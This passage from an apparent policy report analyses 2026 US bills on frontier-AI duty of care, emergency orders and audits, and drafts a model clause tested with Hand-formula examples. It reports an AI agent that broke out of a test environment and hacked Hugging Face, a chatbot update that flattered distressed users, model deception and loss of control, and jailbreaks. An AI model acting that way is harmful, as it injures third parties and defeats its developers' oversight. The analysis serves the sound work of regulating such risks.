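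The injured party is usually a stranger, too, as Hugging Face was. Two bills would address this by creating a right to sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Depending on their terms, the bills could let victims recover purely economic losses, which courts are reluctant to compensate.

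### What the government can already do

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before a full public release. Participation is voluntary, and the review concerns advanced cyber capabilities (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*).

Ten days later the government used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to stop access to two models anyway. Access ended on 12 June and resumed on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The models were presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since Anthropic had published their system card on 9 June.

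Trump has said existing authorities are adequate, and the June suspension partly supports that view. But export controls are a poor fit for a duty of care because they govern who may receive a technology and need not specify which safeguard would make the product acceptable. Three proposals in Congress would replace them with something more specific.

### The Senate negotiators' duty of care

The Senate proposal is the only one of the three that negotiators have called a duty of care. Reuters reported on 11 September 2026 that Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, were discussing it with Amy Klobuchar, the Democrats' main negotiator. The proposal would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks".

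That wording, if it is close to the draft, has the same weakness as KOSA's clause. A developer could truthfully say that it designed its model with that goal and that the dangerous skill appeared anyway. The duty would also need to cover testing and release.

Three days later Reuters reported that the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable." Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and companies to be able to challenge a block in federal court, but they had not settled how broad the blocking power would be.

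A duty to produce evidence on demand is quite strong, because the developer would have to explain itself before anyone was hurt. Under KOSA, by contrast, an enforcer has to build a case about a feature from outside the company. The duty also depends heavily on the secretary, who would choose which companies to ask and judge their answers.

The senators described the bill differently. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, a focus that would leave out the cyber skills that led OpenAI to restrict Astra. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, said the main dispute was over who runs the safety tests, and noted that nobody had published the bill's text.

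Thune defended the idea in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), arguing that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. Trump suggested the same day that he would not sign new rules.

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Newsquawk (2026), citing the Washington news outlet Punchbowl, attributed the delay to disagreements with Anthropic.

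### The FRONTIER Act: who it covers and what it asks

The House proposal has a public text. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Trahan and four others on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of developer:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
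- For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

A laboratory counts as large only if its revenue and its spending both exceed the threshold. One that has spent $2 billion but sells almost nothing would not be large, though it might be running very capable models internally. It would still have to report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer the thresholds and could raise but not lower them, so cheaper training methods could leave dangerous models outside the law.

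By the time it released a model, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on it, including its risk assessments, but would not have to wait for anyone's approval. Large developers would also need a published framework for deciding whether to release a model or use it internally, with an outside audit every year. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report on their safety measures at least every six months and have access to unredacted records.

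A new report is also due after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples include adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model, and publishing weights. This is probably the closest provision in the bill to KOSA's clause, because a single identifiable change requires a new assessment of safety. The bill also sensibly treats publishing weights as a new decision, even if the model has been on sale for a year.

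Internal use gets more attention here than in most proposals. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the licensed verifiers would have to examine it too. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which covers stolen weights, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, points out that these incidents need not have caused harm, and reads "loss of control" as covering a model that breaks out of a test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July breach.

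### The standard that verifiers would apply

Verifiers would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

That test compares a model's total benefits with its total risks, so very useful models can pass it much more easily than the Hand formula. In the invented pathogen example, a model with published weights causes expected harm of $20 million a year, and filtering its training data would cost $2 million and prevent $10 million of that harm. Suppose the model is worth $1 billion a year to its users. Its benefits are fifty times its expected harm, so it passes without the filter. Under the Hand formula, the developer should have paid for the filter, because the formula weighs the cost of each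 precaution against the harm it would prevent.

The text also doesn't directly require a developer to meet the standard. A developer must answer a verifier's recommendations in writing within 14 days, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the answer. The Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections compulsory. As drafted, though, the penalties of up to $1 million a day are for failing to hire, admit or answer the verifier, so a developer could submit a poor plan on time and avoid them. To create a duty of care, a drafter would have to add a sentence requiring the developer to take the precautions.

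### The emergency order

Only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The underlying harm is close to the one in California's SB 53, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

The secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, so if the developer requested a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order. A final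 order would require a written finding that included its factual basis. It would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding.

Except on constitutional claims, no judge could review the order until it became final. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could then set it aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The June suspension of Anthropic's models lasted nearly three weeks, so a suspension that long could begin and end under a provisional order, before a court could hear any non-constitutional challenge. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

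The secretary could limit a model to certain users or purposes instead of banning it outright, or make the restriction depend on "specified safeguards or security measures". In a case like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order could leave the stricter product on sale and suspend the looser one. Such an order would in effect impose a duty over a design feature, even though a capability justifies it.

Published weights are harder to control with an order. An order covers versions of the model that others have fine-tuned or merged, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It does not bind a stranger who has downloaded the weights and works alone.

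How early the secretary could act depends on the definition of "imminent catastrophic risk", which looks circular. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a catastrophic risk is itself just a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today qualifies, even if any disaster is years away. The bill gives no figure for when a chance is "material", so it is unclear whether the pathogen example with published weights would qualify, where the chance of an attack succeeding with the model's help is 1 in 500 a year. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and expect more urgency than the literal reading requires.

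Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill and reads it the narrow way. It wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar criticism, that officials would see a great deal but could act only on large events. For example, OpenAI would have reported the July breach within days, but a secretary would have struggled to show that a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion was close.

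The bill would also prevent any federal official, including the president, from using any other authority to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have blocked the June suspension if it was based mainly on such a risk, but not if it was based on ordinary export policy.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico had obtained. The draft's scope is wider than the House bill's in one respect. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Anthropic framework on which the draft is based covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A developer that spends that much on research would therefore be covered even if it sold nothing.

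The power to stop a model is narrower. It would require a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm exceeding the House bill's threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The House bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

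Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers periodically and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could not act on the report without persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could halt the model.

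Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the Pentagon banned the company in February, four months before the export-control suspension. The general argument for a judge is still reasonable, because a secretary who can stop a product worth billions, with no court review for weeks, could use that power against a company the administration dislikes. American courts can also move quickly, sometimes issuing temporary orders within a day. Judges would find it harder to assess disputed test results, such as three time horizons for the same model.

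| Proposal | What someone must show | To whom | Who can stop a release | Court's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | The developer shows that it takes reasonable steps to prevent harm | The commerce secretary, on request | The federal government, with details unsettled | The developer can challenge a block |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary makes the finding, and defends it at a hearing if the developer asks | The commerce secretary | Reviews final orders afterwards |
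| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties, from one of three sources | A federal judge | The judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Decides before any suspension |

The Senate version requires the developer to justify going ahead, while the other two require the government to justify stopping it. This difference matters a great deal for capabilities because the developer holds most of the evidence.

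### Objections to the two bills

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* is more critical, objecting that the threshold is too high and that laboratories paying their evaluators creates a conflict of interest.

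The second objection also applies to the House bill, since its auditors and verifiers work for the developer too. Like Anthropic's draft for its evaluators, the bill forbids payment that depends on an audit's results, but it also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. However, verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for a careless one.

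The threshold is easier to defend for a suspension than for a milder order. Shutting down a widely used model harms its customers, so it is fair to require evidence of a very large danger. Baker Botts observes that no disclosed incident has yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The threshold concerns risk, so it can be met before anyone has died, but officials would have no past case on which to base an estimate. A drafter could set a lower threshold for orders that only require an extra filter or identity check, and keep the high threshold for a complete halt.

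The parties disagree most about state law. Both bills would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents a uniform national standard as an advantage, and technology groups complain about the cost of complying with different state laws. Democrats have mostly resisted overriding state law. The AI company Anthropic argued in June, according to AFP, that states should keep all their lawmaking power unless Congress passes a strong law, so the disagreement is partly about whether these bills are strong enough to justify the override.

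The House bill would leave generally applicable state law in place, so ordinary negligence and product liability suits should survive. It is less clear what would happen to a state statute that only required frontier developers to take reasonable care at release. That duty is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports, but a developer would argue that an enforcer could hardly apply it without demanding all three.

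### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Congress has passed none of them. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and could advance it without her partner Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the bill, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Limiting the override this way would remove the Democrats' main objection, and probably much of the bill's appeal to Republicans and industry.

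Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda when Democrats take the majority in both chambers in January, so the negotiators' draft would need new terms even if Klobuchar revives it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, has a framework centred on prompt incident reports.

Stricter bills will compete for attention. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid the release of AI systems with capabilities such as entering secured computers without authorisation, and would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

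Anthropic's position has also changed. Its October draft would let a judge halt a model only when disaster was close, but Amodei's November essay proposed letting regulators block a training run whose risks they found unacceptable. Any of these proposals would still need either the signature of the president, who has rejected new rules, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

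## A draft clause tested on four cases

Section 102(a) of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) imposes a duty of reasonable care over design features. A drafter can turn it into a duty on frontier developers by changing one part at a time. The resulting clause is an illustration, and no legislator has proposed it.

### Rewriting section 102(a)

KOSA covers a platform if minors are likely to use it. The illustration covers any company that, counting its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the past year or has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A laboratory that meets either threshold is covered even if it sells nothing. The duty extends to every general-purpose model the company trains, because small models such as OpenAI's o1-mini have outperformed much larger ones in some subjects.

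The draft clause replaces KOSA's "creation and implementation" with "training, evaluation and release". KOSA's words could cover training and release, but they fit evaluation poorly, because a developer could argue that a test doesn't create or implement anything.

Replacing "design feature" with "capability or propensity" is harder because KOSA requires the platform to take care over the same feature that contributes to the harm. That works for autoplay, but a developer can't take care in creating a virology skill it did not know the model would acquire. It can only take care over decisions about the model. The draft clause therefore requires care in training, evaluating and releasing a model, and uses "capability or propensity" to connect the model to the harm.

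The illustration replaces KOSA's seven harms with one threshold and three sources of danger, close to those in California's SB 53 and Anthropic's draft bill. KOSA protects minors, and the outline that the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn published with her AI draft describes a duty to prevent foreseeable harm "to users". The illustration does not specify who the victims must be, because most victims of a pathogen would never have used the model. KOSA also applies where a feature "is" a contributing factor, which suits a service that millions of children already use. The illustration uses "could" instead, because a developer might otherwise reply that no model has yet contributed to a mass-casualty attack.

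Under KOSA, a harm is foreseeable if "a reasonable and prudent person" would agree that it is. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing responsibility for what AI systems do back to people, notes that tort law expects more of those with superior skill or knowledge. The illustration therefore refers to a reasonable developer of such models.

The draft clause cannot keep KOSA's exception for content that a minor deliberately requests, because people who want help with a weapon ask for it. But the exception also protects people's access to information, and if nothing replaced it, a developer worried about the new duty might refuse most questions about biology. The draft clause instead protects material that anyone can already find, an idea that SB 53 also uses, and work by professionals whom the developer has checked.

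With all these changes, the clause reads:

> **Illustration.** (a) A covered developer shall take reasonable care in training, evaluating and releasing a general-purpose model to prevent and mitigate the harms in subsection (b), where a reasonable developer of such models would foresee the harm and agree that a capability or propensity of the model could materially contribute to it. (b) The harms are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion, in a single incident involving (1) a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) a cyberattack, or (3) a model acting outside its developer's control. (c) A person's request for help does not excuse the developer. Subsection (a) does not require a developer to withhold information that anyone can readily find elsewhere in similar form, or to refuse a person whose identity and legitimate work it has checked.

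### The four cases

The cases are autoplay on a video app, an update that causes a chatbot to flatter distressed users, a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test. The chatbot case is based on OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the agent case is based on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The pathogen case is hypothetical.

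| Case | Unit | When care was due | Available precaution | Evidence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | A design feature | When the company built it, and whenever it chose the default settings | Stopping autoplay at night for minors | Experiments on viewing time; staff findings about lost sleep |
| Flattering chatbot | A propensity of the deployed chatbot | Training, when the developer chose the rewards; evaluation; the decision to launch | A test for flattery whose result can block a launch | Earlier internal discussion of the risk; testers' notes; a test plan that omits it |
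| Pathogen | A capability, together with the safeguards around it | Before training, if the developer might publish the weights; otherwise evaluation and release | Filtering the training data; testing for the skill; identity checks for advanced biology | Records of half-hearted tests; failure rates of the safeguards; the memo approving release |
| Agent in a test | The developer's conduct of the test | Evaluation | Isolation that staff keep checking; a live monitor; someone with authority to stop the run | Logs of earlier escapes; alerts that nobody acted on; monitors that the company used elsewhere |

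Outsiders can gather some of the evidence about autoplay by opening an account and watching what happens. In the other cases, the company holds nearly all the evidence. *Operational Agency* would count brittle safeguards, human oversight and the choice of training constraints as evidence of whether the developer took care. It also argues that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. That argument would not apply to a company with no logs, so a statute has to require them.

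### Drafting errors that the cases expose

The illustration rightly leaves out autoplay, which is not a capability of a general-purpose model. But Google owns YouTube and also trains frontier models. If Congress passed both duties, Google's lawyers could argue that the one written specifically for AI developers replaces the others. The clause therefore needs a sentence preserving duties under KOSA and state tort law. Putting "design feature" back into subsection (a) would cover both subjects in one clause, but the duty would then apply to autoplay only above a threshold of 50 casualties in one incident, which an autoplay setting is unlikely to reach.

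The clause makes a worse error with the flattering chatbot. Subsection (a) names propensities, so a reader would expect it to cover the April 2025 update, but the list of harms excludes the update because a chatbot harms people in separate conversations and flattery does not involve a weapon or a cyberattack. Counting injuries over a year instead of in one incident would not help much. With hundreds of millions of users, almost any chatbot would have some part in more than 50 serious injuries, even one that prevented far more than it caused.

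A separate duty to users of consumer chatbots, with named behaviours and no minimum number of victims, would work better. In August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a similar bill for minors, the CHATBOT Act. According to remarks by its chairman, Ted Cruz, published by the committee, companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from facilitating suicidal thoughts in minors. They would also have to refer suicidal children to crisis services. The bill would not protect distressed adults.

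The phrase "propensity of the model" is also too narrow to cover the chatbot, because a developer can produce the same flattery by editing the system prompt. The clause should say "of the model, or of a system in which the developer deploys it".

In the pathogen case, a developer that never tested for the skill could still plead ignorance, so the clause needs the *Borel* rule as well.

The pathogen case also raises the question of jailbreaking, or using prompts to get a model past its refusals. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer might argue in its defence that a user who jailbreaks the model makes an independent choice, which breaks the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the injury. The paper calls it unconscionable to let a developer with weak safety standards rely on this defence, and would allow it only for sophisticated jailbreaks.

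That is a sensible limit, but "sophisticated" needs a careful definition, because a method that took an expert a month to discover may take a novice a minute to copy from a forum. The test should be how hard the method was for the person who used it, and whether a reasonable developer would have expected such attempts. The clause could read, "A person's success in defeating a safeguard does not excuse a developer that should have expected attempts of that kind."

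The case of the agent in a test exposes errors in both subsections. "Reasonable care in evaluation" could mean only that the developer must test thoroughly, and a very thorough test caused the trouble in July. The clause should instead require care in "the conduct of evaluations". If the same agents had broken out while doing ordinary programming for OpenAI's staff, none of the three stages would have applied, so the clause should also include "internal use".

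The harm threshold is also too high for this case. An enforcer would have to persuade a court that a billion-dollar disaster was foreseeable, although the actual event was a serious break-in at one company. Adding "unauthorised access by a model to another person's computer system" to the list, with no minimum loss, would fix this. The victim's losses are a separate matter. OpenAI was both the operator and the developer of the agent in July, and according to Crowell & Moring, the two pending bills on hacking by AI agents would make both operators and developers liable.

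### The Hand formula for autoplay

All the figures in this calculation and the next are invented.

A video app has 1 million users under 17. Each year, autoplay gives 1 in 500 of them a serious sleep problem or compulsive habit that they would not otherwise have had, and each case costs $10,000 in treatment and lost schooling. The expected harm is:

1,000,000 × 1/500 × $10,000 = $20 million a year

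The company could stop autoplay for minors at night. This would cost $1 million in lost advertising and prevent 40% of the harm, or $8 million, so reasonable care clearly requires it. Turning autoplay off by default at all hours instead would cost $4 million and prevent 50% of the harm, or $10 million. The company would spend an extra $3 million to prevent an extra $2 million of harm, so reasonable care does not require it to go beyond the night-time stop.

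The conclusion that the clause requires the night-time stop is fairly safe, because the probability of harm could fall to 1 in 4,000, an eighth of the estimate, before the precaution cost as much as the harm it prevented. The conclusion that the clause doesn't require the default setting is much closer and depends on what counts as a burden. Some of the lost advertising comes from the late-night viewing that makes the children ill, and a court might refuse to count profits from the harm. If it disregarded half of the extra $3 million, the clause would require the default setting too. Section 103 of KOSA avoids this argument by requiring platforms to limit autoplay by default for minors they know about.

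The company can also improve its estimate by turning off autoplay at night for a random group of teenagers and asking them about their sleep. Within a few months, it can find out whether 1 in 500 is roughly right.

### The Hand formula for the pathogen

Suppose a developer has a model that can help novices with virology. An attack that succeeded because of the model would kill 5,000 people, a loss of $50 billion at $10 million per life. The developer could limit advanced biology help to people whose identity and work it has checked. This would cost $8 million a year, including the cost to researchers who wait or give up, and would prevent 80% of the expected harm.

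The developer's experts put the annual probability of such an attack at 1 in 100,000. The government's experts put it at 1 in 1,000.

| Annual probability | Expected harm | Harm prevented | Cost of the checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $8 million | Not due |
| 1 in 5,000 | $10 million | $8 million | $8 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 million | $40 million | $8 million | Due |

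At the lower estimate, the checks cost twenty times as much as the harm they prevent, while at the higher estimate they prevent harm worth five times their cost.

Reasonable experts can disagree about the probability by a factor of a hundred, because it is the product of at least three others, as in the earlier pathogen example. If two experts differ by a little under a factor of five on each of the three, always in the same direction, their products differ by a factor of a hundred. The biology trial with novices was too small to settle even one of the three, which is how much difference a model's help makes.

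No experiment can settle the final figure the way a trial of autoplay can, because nobody can run the attack repeatedly and count the results. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that scholars dispute the formula itself. It also warns against accepting that developers can accurately predict good outcomes when their lawyers argue that harm is impossible to predict. That is a fair point about credibility, since a company that forecasts its product's benefits in detail should explain why it has not estimated the risks, but it does not show which estimate of the risk is right.

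Under a duty of reasonable care alone, then, the result depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show before any attack that reasonable care required the checks, the developer can produce its own experts and probably win. The regulator would probably win on the same evidence if the developer had to show that the checks were not required. After an attack, jurors might find the 1 in 1,000 estimate more believable than before, because they would know that an attack had happened. By then the duty would have failed to prevent 5,000 deaths, and few companies could pay $50 billion in damages.

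A drafter can improve the open standard by telling courts to weigh the whole range of credible estimates instead of choosing the most likely one. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer's experts are right and a 20% chance that the government's are. The weighted probability is 0.8 × 1/100,000 + 0.2 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 4,800, which is just enough to require the checks. A minority view can therefore determine whether the checks are required if the harm is large enough. But this gives each side a strong incentive to find experts with extreme views, and the judge still has to decide which experts are credible.

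### An open standard or a list of required acts

An open standard requires reasonable care and leaves the details to regulators and courts. This is the usual American approach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that the most prominent US proposals for AI laws have relied on tort liability, particularly negligence, for enforcement. The advantage of an open standard is that it covers dangers nobody listed. In the chatbot case, a list written in early 2025 might well have left out flattery, but an enforcer applying an open standard could point to the testers who felt that something was off.

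A list of required acts, such as testing, documenting and restricting access, is much easier to check. It also avoids the argument over probability, because the legislature has already decided that the precaution is worth the burden. The House of Representatives chose a list for online platforms. According to Biometric Update, nothing in the relevant section of the House committee's text may "impose a duty of care on a provider of a covered platform".

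Even a precise list of requirements can fail. If a statute had required developers to isolate their test systems, OpenAI could have replied that it had done so in July, since its agents were supposed to have no internet access. The stronger case against the company is that in May its staff had seen agents reaching the internet.

The third option combines the two, by treating compliance with the list as evidence of care. Legislators can choose how much the evidence is worth:

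- Under a safe harbour, a developer that performs the listed acts cannot be liable.
- Under a presumption, the enforcer has to show why the listed acts were not enough.
- Under ordinary negligence law, compliance is one piece of evidence among others.

A safe harbour gives companies the most certainty, but it would have protected OpenAI in both real cases if the list had been slightly wrong. If complying with the list counts only as ordinary evidence, companies have little reason to welcome it, since they would bear its costs and still have to argue the whole case in court.

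A presumption with an exception for warnings seems to fit the four cases best. The illustration could add:

> (d) Before releasing a model or using it internally, a covered developer shall (1) test it for capabilities and propensities that could contribute to the harms in subsection (b), and for behaviour that the developer's own published rules forbid; (2) record the tests, the effort spent on them and the reasons for its decision; and (3) restrict access to any capability above a threshold that the agency has set.
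>
> (e) A developer that omits an act in subsection (d) breaches subsection (a). If a developer performs all of those acts, a court shall presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the developer had a warning of danger that those acts did not address and that a reasonable developer would have investigated.

Testing against the developer's own rules would have covered flattery, which OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged. The testers' unease in April 2025 and the agents' activity in May 2026 are both warnings that would remove the presumption. In the pathogen case, the enforcer would only have to show that the skill exceeded the threshold and that the developer had left access open. It would not have to prove any probability of attack.

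Developers would object that almost any employee's complaint could count as a warning. The reference to a reasonable developer limits this, but it also brings back some of the uncertainty that the list was supposed to remove. More worryingly, managers might discourage staff from writing down their concerns. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts, and a clause that gives legal weight to warnings needs to include the same protection.

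If the agency bases the list on what most developers already do, compliance with industry custom becomes a defence, which Judge Hand refused to allow the tug company in *The T.J. Hooper*. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a proposal for managing the systemic risks of frontier AI, would instead judge what is reasonable by specialist knowledge of the risk.

The hundredfold disagreement about the pathogen remains under the access threshold in subsection (d), but one agency rules on it in advance, after public argument, instead of leaving it to different juries after an attack. The agency could set the wrong threshold, and even a correct one will go out of date. Once freely available models have the same virology skill, identity checks on one company's model will burden researchers as much as before and prevent much less. Better tools may also make a lower level of skill dangerous. The agency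 would need to review the threshold at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, with the power to raise or lower it.
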